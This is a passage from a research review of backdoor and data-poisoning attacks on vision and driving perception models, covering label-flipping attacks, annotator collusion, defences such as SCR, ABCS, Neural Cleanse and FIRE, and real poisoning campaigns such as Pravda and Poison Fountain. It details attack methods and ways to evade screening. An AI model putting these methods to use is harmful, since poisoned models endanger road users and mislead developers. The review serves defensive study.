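These simulated workers try to spoil the labels in general, so they can be identified from their records. Neither simulation included workers who answered honestly except on items with a chosen feature.

### Triggers that are already in the picture

An annotator can try to plant a backdoor by mislabelling training images that already share some feature. *Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) used combinations of ordinary objects as that feature to attack multi-label models, which are trained to label every object in a picture. In COCO, the researchers deleted the "traffic light" label from the training images labelled with a person, a car and a traffic light. These were 1.5% of the training set, or about 1,200 images. In two smaller datasets, they deleted "car" wherever a person and a car appeared together.

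| Dataset | Images relabelled | Success, attention-based model | Success, graph-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 1.5% | 89.1% | 96.1% |
| VOC 2007 | 5% | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| VOC 2012 | 5% | 85.5% | 85.0% |

The percentages cover only test images that an unpoisoned model labelled correctly. Chen and colleagues' headline figure of 98.2% is the highest value reached during training, whereas the table gives results for the models a developer would have kept for their accuracy on clean images.

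The attacker in this study is a labelling company that can examine the whole dataset before choosing a trigger. But the trigger is an everyday scene, so the attacker has little control over when it appears. A model that overlooks traffic lights whenever people and cars are present will fail at ordinary junctions. On COCO, the average score across all 80 categories fell only from 90.0 to 89.5, but scores for single categories can show much larger drops. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack on both VOC datasets in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*. They found an overall score of about 92, but only 73–75 for the class under attack.

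Chen and colleagues found that triggers combining two objects worked better than those combining more. When a trigger has many parts, the dataset contains many correctly labelled images with most of those parts, and the model learns the right label from them.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) studies a related attack on models that assign one label per image. If the attacker relabels every picture taken on a cloudy day, the model may learn to associate clouds with the attacker's chosen class. Each cloudy picture that keeps its true label weakens this association. The experiments instead used a weighted sum of the pixel values in the bottom right corner as the trigger. After the researchers relabelled 5% of CIFAR-10 (2,500 images), one network assigned the attacker's class to 89.9% of test images that naturally had the trigger, and to 48.2% of those that the researchers had altered slightly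 to add it. For a second network, the figures were 62.7% and 39.1%.

### Triggers that appear in no training picture

Jha and colleagues showed that the trigger needn't be in the training images at all. Their attack, FLIP, has three steps:

1. The attacker trains "expert" models on a conventionally poisoned copy of the dataset, with the trigger pasted into images, and records how the parameters change.
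2. A program searches for labels for the *clean* images that would change the parameters in the same way.
3. The attacker falsifies the labels for which the program most strongly prefers a wrong class.

For the second step, let $\theta_k$ be an expert's parameters at step $k$, $\theta_{k+1}$ its parameters after training on a poisoned batch, and $\phi_{k+1}$ the result of training on the clean images with the new labels instead. The program adjusts the labels to minimise

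$$\frac{\|\theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k\|^2}.$$

If this were zero at every step, the victim's model would end up identical to the backdoored expert, without ever having seen the trigger.

The table shows how often a network trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images classified trucks with the trigger as the attacker's chosen class. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

| False labels | Share of dataset | Faint wave pattern | Patches in four corners | Three altered pixels |
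|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.3% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 1% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

With 1,000 false labels and the wave pattern, accuracy on clean images fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. Simpler ways of choosing the images needed roughly ten times as many false labels. The success rate also depended on the victim's network. With the wave pattern and 1,000 false labels, it was 81.2% on a second network and 48.0% on a third.

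Dey and Islam (2026) reproduced the wave result in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reaching 99.7% with 1,500 false labels. For the patch, they got 32.4% in a single run, compared with the published 99.9%. This may be partly because their patch covered nine pixels in one corner, while Jha and colleagues' covered all four corners.

Dey and Islam also found that, of the 1,500 labels the attack changed, 1,297 were on trucks and 1,209 became "deer". A careful person would not mistake a truck for a deer, so a second person checking the labels would catch most of these. In a version that relabeled dogs as cats, 1,416 of the changed labels were on dogs and 1,499 became "cat". A reviewer could more easily take these for honest mistakes.

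FLIP's success rates are for an attacker who can falsify any label in the dataset. When Xu and colleagues limited the annotator to a tenth of the dataset, FLIP's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 20.4%, compared with 90.3% for their own attack. They train an image generator to find a natural variation within each class, such as background colour, that a network can easily distinguish. The attacker relabels the training images in which that variation is strongest, and later uses the generator to add the variation to a picture. When the attacker had access to the whole dataset, relabelling 0.1% of the images outside the target class (about 45) gave a success rate of 98.5%.

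The 90.3% is surprising because the other nine tenths of the dataset must contain many similar images with correct labels. A possible explanation for the result is that the generator produces a stronger version of the feature than most natural images have. The generator also limits the attack because it edits the digital file and requires the picture's true class, so a person standing in front of a car's camera could not use it.

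### Boxes, masks and 3D labels

The umbrella attack by Zhao and colleagues remains the best label-only attack on object detectors, and it can also make a detector get two objects wrong at once. When they changed the labels of both the person and the umbrella to other classes, both errors appeared together in 99.99% of video frames on average. Deleting both boxes worked in 95.4% of frames. Reviewers might notice so many missing boxes, so *ShrinkBox* (2025) only makes boxes smaller, although it also needs an edited image.

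Li and colleagues tried several attacks on segmentation models that changed the labels but not the images. In one, they relabelled people as palm trees in images that contained a wall. In another, they labelled every pixel of such images "wall". When test images contained a wall, models trained on the second set of labels classified 51–72% of pixels as "wall", compared with 15–17% for clean models. Xu and colleagues also extended their attack to segmentation on VOC 2012, but the average error they reported doesn't show how many objects disappeared from the predictions.

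The LiDAR attacks with false labels also edited the scans or the camera images. An annotator of 3D boxes could try an attack by changing labels alone, such as deleting the box around every car with luggage on its roof. The experiments did not test this, and any correctly labeled car with roof luggage in the training data would weaken the attack.

### How many labels a group of colluders can change

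Repeated labelling makes sabotage much harder if the developer assigns the work at random. Suppose 5,000 items contain the feature that the colluders have agreed to mislabel. A share $f$ of a large pool of workers collude, and honest workers are always right. With one label per item and $f = 5\%$, the colluders falsify $0.05 \times 5{,}000 = 250$ labels. If three workers label each item and the majority wins, at least two of the three must be colluders. The probability is

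$$3f^2(1-f) + f^3 = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.725\%,$$

which gives about 36 false labels. To get 250, the colluders would need about $250 / 0.00725 \approx 34{,}500$ eligible items. The table shows the expected number of false labels among 5,000 eligible items.

| Share of workers who collude | One label each | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 36 | 6 |
| 10% | 500 | 140 | 43 |
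| 20% | 1,000 | 520 | 290 |

Even 250 false labels might not create a backdoor, because the other 4,750 items with the same feature have correct labels, so 95% of the examples train the model to ignore it. Zhao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by relabelling every matching image they found. FLIP would also be less effective. If it required false labels on 1,000 particular images and 5% of workers colluded, about 50 of those images would receive them under single labelling, and 7 under a majority vote of three. Even 150 false labels had little effect in Jha and colleagues' tests. The colluders could instead design an attack around the images they happen to receive, as Xu and colleagues did, but a majority vote would still overrule most of their answers.

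Honest mistakes help the attackers somewhat. If honest workers choose the attackers' label by accident 2% of the time, the chance that any one answer is false rises from 5% to $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.02 = 6.9\%$. A majority vote among three workers then mislabels 1.36% of items, or 68 of the 5,000.

Colluders do far more damage when they are assigned to the same items. Developers often send whole batches to one team, because its members know the instructions and someone is responsible for the result. If 5% of the batches go to teams made up entirely of colluders, all three answers to 250 items are false and the majority vote can't correct them. A dishonest contractor who labels the entire dataset controls all 5,000 items and can fabricate the second and third answers. Colluders who pick their own tasks can also all choose the items they want to mislabel.

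Fake accounts have a similar effect. If 50 of 1,000 workers collude and each uses five accounts, they hold 250 of the 1,200 accounts, or 20.8%. If every account gets an equal amount of work, the majority of three labels is false for 11.2% of items. That is about 560 of the 5,000, fifteen times as many as when the same 50 colluders have one account each.

A developer can protect a dataset better by controlling who labels it than by buying more labels. Three labels from three unrelated companies offer better protection than five from one company, as long as the companies don't subcontract to the same people.

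### Fraud for money and sabotage

Workers do cheat, mostly in ways that save effort or get them paid. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* found signs of spammers in two real crowdsourced datasets. *The Shape of and Solutions to the MTurk Quality Crisis* (Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues, 2020) analysed 38 studies and found growing numbers of participants who used rented servers to get into surveys that should have excluded them. These participants gave particularly poor answers. Hiding a connection can also help one person run several accounts, but the number of hidden connections doesn't measure the number of duplicate workers.

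Undisclosed use of AI is common in at least some tasks. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text. The figure comes from a writing task, which was much easier to hand to a chatbot in 2023 than drawing boxes around cars.

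These workers need not have wanted to harm the model, but the findings show that people can get past the controls on identity and effort, and a saboteur could use the same gaps. Ordinary errors would also help hide deliberate ones. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% of the labels in a Google dataset of emotions were badly wrong, and a few hundred deliberate errors would hardly stand out in such a dataset.

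Workers' use of AI also undermines repeated labelling, even when nobody intends harm. If three workers pass the same picture to the same model, the developer pays for three labels that are not independent. An error by the model would then look like unanimous agreement among the workers.

### When a model does the labelling

Fleets already get most of their labels from software, so a dishonest annotator has fewer to falsify. But a false label can do more harm in the data used to train that software than in the final dataset, because the software may repeat the error on every similar recording. The 250 false labels from the calculation would be 0.025% of a million human labels, but 2.5% of a set of 10,000 used to train the software.

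A backdoor in the labelling model does not automatically pass to the model that learns from its labels. Jha and colleagues trained a teacher model on conventionally poisoned images until the trigger worked 99.9% of the time, then used it to label clean images for a student model. The trigger worked on the student only 0.2% of the time. The clean images didn't contain the trigger, so the teacher had labelled them normally.

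Jha and colleagues then modified FLIP for this situation. A teacher's label can be a list of probabilities, such as 80% truck and 20% deer, so an attacker can alter it slightly instead of changing the whole label to "deer". With such labels the backdoor did reach the student, and accuracy fell less than with ordinary false labels. But they computed the labels for training images they already had. An attacker who publishes a labelling model would have to make it produce labels with the same effect for images that only the developer has.

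The developer's own recordings can also contain the trigger. A backdoored labelling model would then mislabel every example, and there would be no honest majority of annotators to limit the effect, as there is when human annotators collude.

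## Tests of methods for finding poisoned samples and backdoored models

A developer who fears a backdoor in a labelling model or the model that runs on the vehicle can look for it in three places. Each search depends on a different assumption about the attack.

- Data screening works if poisoned samples look different from clean ones with the same label, or if the model learns them at a different speed.
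- Model inspection works if the backdoor leaves an unusual mark on the finished model, such as a small pattern that turns almost any image into one class.
- Input monitoring works if triggered inputs behave differently from ordinary ones while the model is in use.

### Comparing each picture with trusted ones

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, screen data with the help of a few pictures that the developer knows to be clean. Their method has four steps:

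1. Train a classifier on the suspect data and record the list of numbers $h$ that a late layer produces for each picture.
2. Imitate each list as closely as possible with a weighted average of the lists $h_j$ from 30 trusted pictures with the same label, and keep the remainder: $r = h - \sum_j \alpha_j h_j$, where the weights $\alpha_j$ are not negative and add up to 1.
3. For each label, estimate whether a group of remainders shares a common shift, and select any label whose shift is far stronger than is typical.
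4. Within the selected labels, flag pictures whose remainders lie further along the shared direction than those of the trusted pictures.

Suppose an attacker has taken pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them and labelled them "speed limit". No mixture of trusted speed-limit signs reproduces the square, so every poisoned picture leaves a similar remainder. A clean but unusual picture also leaves a large remainder, but usually in a different direction from the others. When the researchers scored pictures by the size of the remainder alone, average detection on CIFAR-100 fell from 99.9% to 16.0%.

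The tests covered twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). Most poison rates were 1% or 5%. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of poisoned images flagged, and the second is the share of clean images flagged by mistake. The last column gives the lowest detection rate for any single attack.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Lowest detection |
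|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% | 98.2% |
| Confusion Training | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% | 0% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2% / 5.0% | 68.8% / 5.1% | 77.8% / 5.0% | 17.6% |
| SPECTRE | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% | 17.2% |

SPECTRE did this badly even though the researchers gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images. Several other methods failed against clean-label attacks. In one such attack on CIFAR-10, three of the eight methods compared with SCR found at most 0.2% of the poisoned images, while SCR found all of them. On the two larger datasets, only one clean-label attack worked well enough to include.

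SCR's false-alarm rates are low overall, but the clean pictures it discards all come from the labels it selects. In the paper's worked example, it selected only the attacked label. If that holds generally, a false-alarm rate of 0.43% on CIFAR-100 means that SCR discards about 215 clean pictures from a class of 500. On CIFAR-10, it would discard about a fifth of the attacked class. After retraining, the models recognised that class 2 to 4 percentage points less often than models trained on data from which the researchers had removed all the poisoned pictures and no others.

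The method also needs one label to stand out, so an attack on many labels at once could hide the shift. Yang and colleagues leave that case to future work. Without the selection step, SCR would flag 47–63% of all clean pictures.

SCR detected even small numbers of poisoned pictures in these tests, finding all 50 in one CIFAR-100 test and all 250 in one Tiny ImageNet test. But those pictures made up 10% and 50% of their classes, and the poisoned share of a class was never much below 9% in the main tests. In a class of 400,000, 250 poisoned pictures would make up 0.06%, and the shift they share might be too faint to notice.

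### Watching what the model learns first

Models usually learn a backdoor quickly, because one simple pattern predicts the label every time. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) uses this to find poisoned samples without any trusted pictures. Its method, HARVEY, trains a model on the whole dataset and selects the half of the samples that the model fits best, which should contain most of the poison. A new model then trains on that half and unlearns the other. Over 20 rounds, the suspect group shrinks and the model becomes specialised in the backdoor. The specialised model flags any sample whose label it gives a probability above 50%. It also flags many clean pictures from the target class, so HARVEY uses an earlier, less specialised version to clear some of them.

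When 10% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned with a BadNets-style patch, HARVEY flagged all 5,000 poisoned images and about 4,000 clean ones, or 9% of the clean data. After models were retrained on the unflagged data, no attack in the study succeeded more than 2% of the time, including a clean-label attack that poisoned half of the target class.

HARVEY's success did not extend to newer attacks. In *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2026) retested it on German traffic signs with 5% of the training data poisoned. One attack that altered only the smooth, large-scale variations in an image still succeeded 99.8% of the time. Another, which used a fainter trigger in training than in use, succeeded 96.7% of the time.

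Their new method, ABCS, doesn't try to find every poisoned sample. It looks for a group of clean samples large enough to train on, and it chooses the ones that keep the model uncertain. The measure is entropy,

$$H(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x),$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. Entropy is zero when the model is sure and highest when all classes seem equally likely. ABCS adds up each sample's entropy over 40 passes through the data, after ten warm-up passes. In each pass it also makes the model less confident about the uncertain samples, which widens the gap between them and the poison. It keeps the samples with the highest totals and trains a new model on them from scratch.

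In the tests, ABCS kept about 55% of CIFAR-10 and, in the one traffic-sign test that reports the figure, 33% of the traffic-sign pictures. Accuracy hardly changed. The two attacks that had defeated HARVEY succeeded at most 8% of the time against ABCS. The method can discard two thirds of the traffic-sign pictures with little loss of accuracy because many of them are nearly redundant and it keeps the difficult ones.

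That preference could become a weakness when very little of the data is poisoned. A model that has not yet learned the backdoor is uncertain about the poisoned samples, so ABCS may keep them. At a poison rate of 1%, or 500 pictures in CIFAR-10, the model learned the backdoor more slowly and ABCS kept a few more poisoned pictures, though attack success stayed below 5%. Nobody has shown what happens when 500 pictures in a hundred million are poisoned.

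### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows that ABCS looks for easy samples can make the poison harder to learn. Zhao and Wressnegger tested several ways to do this. Poisoning the pictures that were hardest for a clean model raised attack success after screening to 11.7% in the worst case. Mixing four triggers barely helped the attacker.

Giving some poisoned pictures random labels was the most effective way to get an attack past screening. When half of the poisoned pictures carried a random label instead of the attacker's chosen one, one attack succeeded 30.0% of the time after screening. On an unscreened dataset, the random labels lowered the same attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 71.3%.

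HARVEY was tested against a different trick, in which the attacker filled part of the dataset with copies of one clean picture, hoping that the method would mistake this easy group for the poison. Attack success stayed below 3%, but accuracy fell to 88–92% because the copies had replaced useful pictures. These attackers all started with thousands of poisoned pictures. An outsider with a few hundred can spare fewer for random labels, but may also have less need to hide.

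### Screening 400 million images

Detection rates above 90% can still leave a developer with an impractical pile of alarms. Suppose 250 poisoned images sit in a scraped dataset of 400 million, and a screen catches 90% of poison with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Then

$$0.1 \times 250 = 25 \text{ poisoned images remain}, \qquad 0.01 \times 400{,}000{,}000 = 4{,}000{,}000 \text{ clean images flagged}.$$

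Only about one in 17,800 flagged images is poisoned. A person who spent five seconds on each flagged image would need more than 5,500 hours, almost three years of full-time work. That person might still see nothing wrong with a clean-label sample. Even at SCR's lowest average false-alarm rate, 0.23%, the screen would flag 920,000 clean images.

For scraped data, the developer can skip the review and delete everything flagged, since losing 1% of 400 million web pictures hardly matters. It is unknown whether the 25 poisoned images that remain could implant a backdoor, because the attacks that worked with so few images used far smaller datasets. But an attacker who expects 90% detection can insert 2,500 images so that 250 remain, and lapsed domains were cheap enough in 2023 to do this.

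Deleting 1% of a fleet's recordings is riskier because the recordings deleted by mistake are unlikely to be a random sample. A sofa in the road looks different from the rest of the data whether or not somebody put it there to poison a model. Waymo's search for unusual situations kept about 0.03% of the miles driven, so a screen with a 1% false-alarm rate could discard all of those scenes and 30 times as much ordinary driving. A fleet developer would do better to check where unusual clips came from before discarding them.

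### Searching the finished model for a trigger

A company that buys a model or downloads a backbone often has no training data to screen. It can still search for a trigger. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, takes each class $c$ in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign ordinary pictures to it:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta} \; \sum_x L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\, c\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1.$$

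The pattern $\Delta$ holds the colours of the patch, and the mask $m$ determines which pixels it covers. The loss $L$ is small when the model outputs $c$, the last term penalises large patches with strength $\lambda$, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Making a clean sign classifier label every sign as a speed-limit sign should require repainting much of the picture. With the yellow-square backdoor, a small square is enough, so the speed-limit class needs a far smaller patch than the others, which gives the developer reason to suspect a backdoor.

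The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Evaluators gave competing teams a mix of clean and backdoored models, and the teams had to identify the backdoored ones. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later rounds covered object detectors, language models and software that detects malware. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give the programme's final conclusions in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*.

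The two approaches that did best were analyzing the model's parameters and searching for the trigger. Parameter analysis looks for statistical anomalies without running the model on any input. It is fast and works well for small models when the developer has similar models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint. Trigger search, which Neural Cleanse uses, takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Teams had to do substantial new work to adapt either approach to each kind of model. Reese and colleagues describe traditional detection as obsolete for large language models because there are too many possible text triggers to search.

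TrojAI also found triggers that nobody had planted. If every cow in a model's training images is on grass, the model may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and a search for backdoors can find this shortcut too. The developer should probably fix either a shortcut or a backdoor, but finding a trigger does not prove poisoning.

Failing to find a trigger is even weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor. The search described here looks for a small patch in a fixed place, so there is no particular reason to expect it to find triggers such as a person under an umbrella or a fallen traffic cone beside an upright one.

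### Correcting answers on the road

Once the model is in use, a developer can check each input for a trigger. STRIP, another early method, blends the input with other pictures and compares the model's answers. Blending normally makes the answers vary, so if they hardly change, the input may contain a trigger that overrides everything else in the picture. The developer must still decide how the system should respond to a flagged input, such as whether a self-driving car should stop at a stop sign it has flagged as suspicious.

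Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, therefore try to recover the right answer. They rely on a separate detector to flag suspicious inputs, and assume that a trigger shifts the model's internal numbers in roughly the same direction every time. Before use, FIRE averages these numbers over 100 clean pictures at several layers. For each flagged input, it also processes a copy with blurring and altered colours, which tends to damage the trigger more than the object. It then estimates the shift as

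$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{\text{flagged}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{\text{flagged}} - \mu_{\text{altered}}),$$

where each $\mu$ is an average for one group of pictures. FIRE subtracts $b$ and lets the model finish its calculation, starting at the earliest layer and stopping as soon as the answer changes.

In tests with seven attacks and a 10% poisoning rate, FIRE corrected the classification of an average of 22% of the first triggered pictures on CIFAR-10 and 73% by the tenth. On traffic signs, the averages were 56% and 66%. The first few pictures matter most for a car that meets one altered sign. A much simpler method, shrinking the picture and padding its edges, corrected 59% of the first pictures on CIFAR-10 and 41% on traffic signs. FIRE took 11–27 milliseconds per picture, compared with about 1.4 seconds or more for a competing method that redraws the image.

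False alarms are a greater problem than these averages suggest. Ahlers and colleagues tested streams in which up to 20% of the flagged images were clean, and the correction rate at the tenth image fell only to 69%. But on a drive with no triggers, every flagged image is clean. A camera that records ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 360 of them. FIRE tries to change the model's answer for flagged images, and it introduces an error whenever it changes a correct one.

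### Retraining on trusted data

A developer who finds a backdoor can retrain from scratch on screened data. After SCR removed the pictures it flagged, the trigger worked on retrained models less than 1% of the time on average. When the same number of pictures was removed from each class at random, the trigger still worked between 60% and 94% of the time, so the improvement came from finding the right pictures.

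Retraining a large backbone from scratch is expensive, and the buyer of a finished model can't do it. The alternative is to repair the model with a small set of trusted samples. Zhao and Wressnegger tested two such methods on CIFAR-10. Both cut attack success to below 5%, though in one case accuracy fell by six points. Backdoors designed to withstand fine-tuning, such as Wang and colleagues', may be harder to remove.

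Training a model on trusted pictures without the trigger does not directly teach it to ignore the trigger. If a search has recovered the trigger, the developer can do this more directly by pasting it onto correctly labelled pictures and training the model on those. This depends on the search having recovered the whole of the real trigger. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, since some of the weakness may remain after the repair.

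### Detectors, segmentation and LiDAR

SCR, HARVEY and FIRE have been tested only on image classifiers, and ABCS only on image classifiers and short texts. Adapting them to other perception models is not simple. For example, a street scene has no single label, so a developer applying SCR to an object detector could cut out each labelled object and compare it with trusted examples of its class. This might expose a stop sign labelled "speed limit", but it would miss a disappearance attack, because the attacker has deleted the box that marks the object to cut out.

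Methods that track how quickly a model learns each example could miss a false box if they average over the whole scene, which may also contain thirty correct boxes. Scoring each box separately would help, but not when an attacker has removed a box, because there would be nothing to score. In segmentation, a developer could score every pixel, but pixels at boundaries and on distant objects are naturally uncertain. In LiDAR, a distant pedestrian may consist of only a few points, so a clean example can look as odd as a poisoned one.

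TrojAI held a round for object detectors in 2022, and one team adapted the trigger search to them. The search must cover more possibilities than in a classifier, because the backdoor might make the detector miss an object, mislabel it or report one that isn't there. For segmentation, defenders could start with the traces of missing cars that Brosch and Maag found inside backdoored models. Defences against the LiDAR attacks have not been tested as extensively.

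Testing a perception model directly with suspected triggers avoids these difficulties, but only for triggers the developer thinks of. If a model correctly reads 1,000 independent photographs of stop signs with yellow squares, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate under those conditions is below about $3/1{,}000 = 0.3\%$. The same test would not detect a backdoor triggered by a red sticker.

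## Recorded cases of poisoned public data

Lapsed domains had been on sale for years before anyone measured how much training data their buyers could control, so someone could have carried out the attack long before 2023. Carlini and colleagues made the most direct attempt to find out whether anyone had.

### The search for bought domains

The researchers looked for domains whose images and owner had both changed since the dataset's release. Registration records showed when each domain was last bought. They could find changed images by comparing either cryptographic hashes or CLIP embeddings. Comparing embeddings avoids flagging most harmless changes but can miss an image that an attacker has carefully altered.

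The original CC3M images were available for comparison. Among domains with more than ten images, comparing embeddings identified one suspicious domain, which a squatter had bought and set to answer every image request with an advertisement. Comparing hashes identified two more, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse for a while and had re-encoded their images. The squatter presumably wanted advertising income, but anyone who downloaded CC3M after the purchase received adverts paired with unrelated captions, through the same mechanism as split-view poisoning.

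For LAION-400M, the researchers had only the embeddings of the original images. They compared these with their own downloads from April and August 2022, and counted an image as changed if the similarity was below 0.99. By August, 183 million images had changed, on 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains. That was too many to investigate, so they examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images. None looked malicious. Many still had their original owners, some were for sale, and some had hidden registration details.

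This is good evidence against a large, clumsy attack. An attacker who bought the domains with the most images would probably have been among the 700. Someone who bought ten small domains had a much better chance of escaping. A random sample of 3,000 would include one of them with a probability of only about

$$10 \times \frac{3{,}000}{4{,}200{,}000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

The method would also miss an attacker who broke into a website without buying it, or who added a trigger too small to push the similarity below 0.99. It could also miss poisoning if a server sent different images to different visitors. The last download took place before the paper made the attack public. Anyone repeating the search now could use the image hashes that several maintainers have since published, but would have to rule out many harmless changes.

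### What counts as a case

Evidence of successful poisoning has to show that somebody published the material, a developer trained a model on it, and the model then behaved differently. The last of these is easy to misjudge when a chatbot can search the web, because it may be repeating material it found in a search rather than in training.

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search results falsely reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from J.D. Vance. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) explains that members of the subreddit r/poisonai had been spreading a story about Vance and rabies. The search tool read web pages when the user asked the question, so the error did not require its models to have trained on the story. Removing the pages would stop the error, whereas a model that has learned a falsehood keeps it until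 someone retrains or corrects it.

### Artists and activists

Nightshade is a free program that makes faint changes to a picture so that an image generator trained on it learns something false. Shan, Ding and colleagues reasoned in *Nightshade* (2023) that such generators train on billions of images but far fewer of any one subject, so poison aimed at a single subject competes with fewer clean images. The program received 250,000 downloads in five days (University of Chicago, 2024). By June 2025, Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that makes an artist's style harder to copy, had almost nine million downloads between them, according to the University of Cambridge (2025).

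Those figures count copies of the software, and one user may have posted a thousand altered pictures while another posted none. Shan and colleagues also expected crawlers to collect only some of the pictures. The evidence of damage comes from their experiments, and the download counts don't show whether any company's generator has been damaged.

Developers can also filter out Nightshade images. *LightShed*, a detection method from 2025, recognised 99.98% of them in tests and raised no false alarms on clean images. At that rate, about 200 out of a million altered images would get through. Screening works much better here than in general because Nightshade is public, so defenders can run it to produce as many examples as they need. They would not have this advantage against an attacker who kept the method private.

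Pictures that artists alter with Nightshade and post on Instagram could end up in the training data of a backbone such as DINOv3. But Nightshade targets the link between pictures and words, and DINOv3's main network learns without captions.

The campaigns of 2026 aim more broadly to make future models less useful by feeding them large amounts of bad material, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. Poison Fountain, which started in January, asks website owners to hide links in their pages that lead crawlers to a nearly endless supply of computer code with deliberate errors. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the project's statement that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore adds that it is not yet known how many sites will take part or whether AI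 companies can easily remove the code.

AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the Reddit group, which it calls r/poison, had 46,000 followers by August. Follower and download counts show interest, but neither campaign has produced public evidence that a developer trained on its material.

These campaigns may also do little damage because models learn from all the working code on the web as well as the faulty code. Clean data interferes less with a backdoor, since hardly any clean sample contains its trigger. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, a bias without a trigger mostly faded during later training.

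### Networks that publish for AI systems

The best-known case is Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, thought the network's main audience was probably AI systems. It also reports that the monitoring company NewsGuard counted 3.6 million Pravda articles in 2024 and found that chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their answers.

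NewsGuard's 33% figure doesn't measure poisoned training data. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) object in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that NewsGuard used obscure questions, did not publish all of them, and mixed answers that repeated a false claim with answers that flagged it as false. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, several times each and from two countries. Of 416 answers, 21 supported the false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site, nearly always in response to very specific questions that few reputable outlets had covered. They conclude that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information and that Russia had not "groomed" them.

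All four chatbots were connected to search engines, so neither audit can show whether a model had learned a claim in training or just looked it up. The pattern that Alyukov and colleagues found doesn't show this either. They expected a groomed model to cite Pravda on a wide range of topics, but a falsehood learned in training should also last best on obscure topics, where little else in the data contradicts it.

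DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) comes closer to testing the training data. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, searched Common Crawl for material from several influence operations. It then gave the opening sentences of known articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without chatbot training, to see whether it would continue the articles word for word. The model's training data ended in December 2023.

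| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda, English site | 37 articles by November 2024, about 40,000 by November 2025 | Mostly too recent to test |
| Article on Ukrainian "biolabs" from the Russian state outlet RT | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Doppelgänger, a Russian operation | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
| Glassbridge, pro-Chinese news sites | Pages without their text | No |
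| Press release circulated on Glassbridge sites | Pages with their text | Almost word for word |

Common Crawl didn't capture the text of Glassbridge's news articles. The sites load it with a script after the page opens, and Common Crawl's program doesn't run scripts, so it saved empty pages.

Word-for-word recall is strong evidence that a text was in the training data, but it doesn't show which website supplied the copy, and a press release normally appears on many. A failure to recall is weaker evidence, because models memorise only part of their training data. Archived pages don't always reach a model, as DFRLab concludes from the Doppelgänger result, but the model in that case could have trained on the pages without memorising them.

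Pravda's 40,000 pages aren't comparable to the 250 documents that implanted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' language models, because those documents taught a response to a trigger phrase, whereas Pravda's articles make ordinary claims about the news. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language data, partly in response to the Pravda network. Filtering by domain won't catch every copy, however. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites among Wikipedia's sources and in the notes that users of X add to posts.

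Israel has spent at least $100 million since 2023 on influencing US opinion, and some of its influence spending went on placing articles online for chatbots to pick up, according to *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* (Novak, 2026). This is evidence that the articles were published, but not that chatbots picked them up.

### State media in the training data

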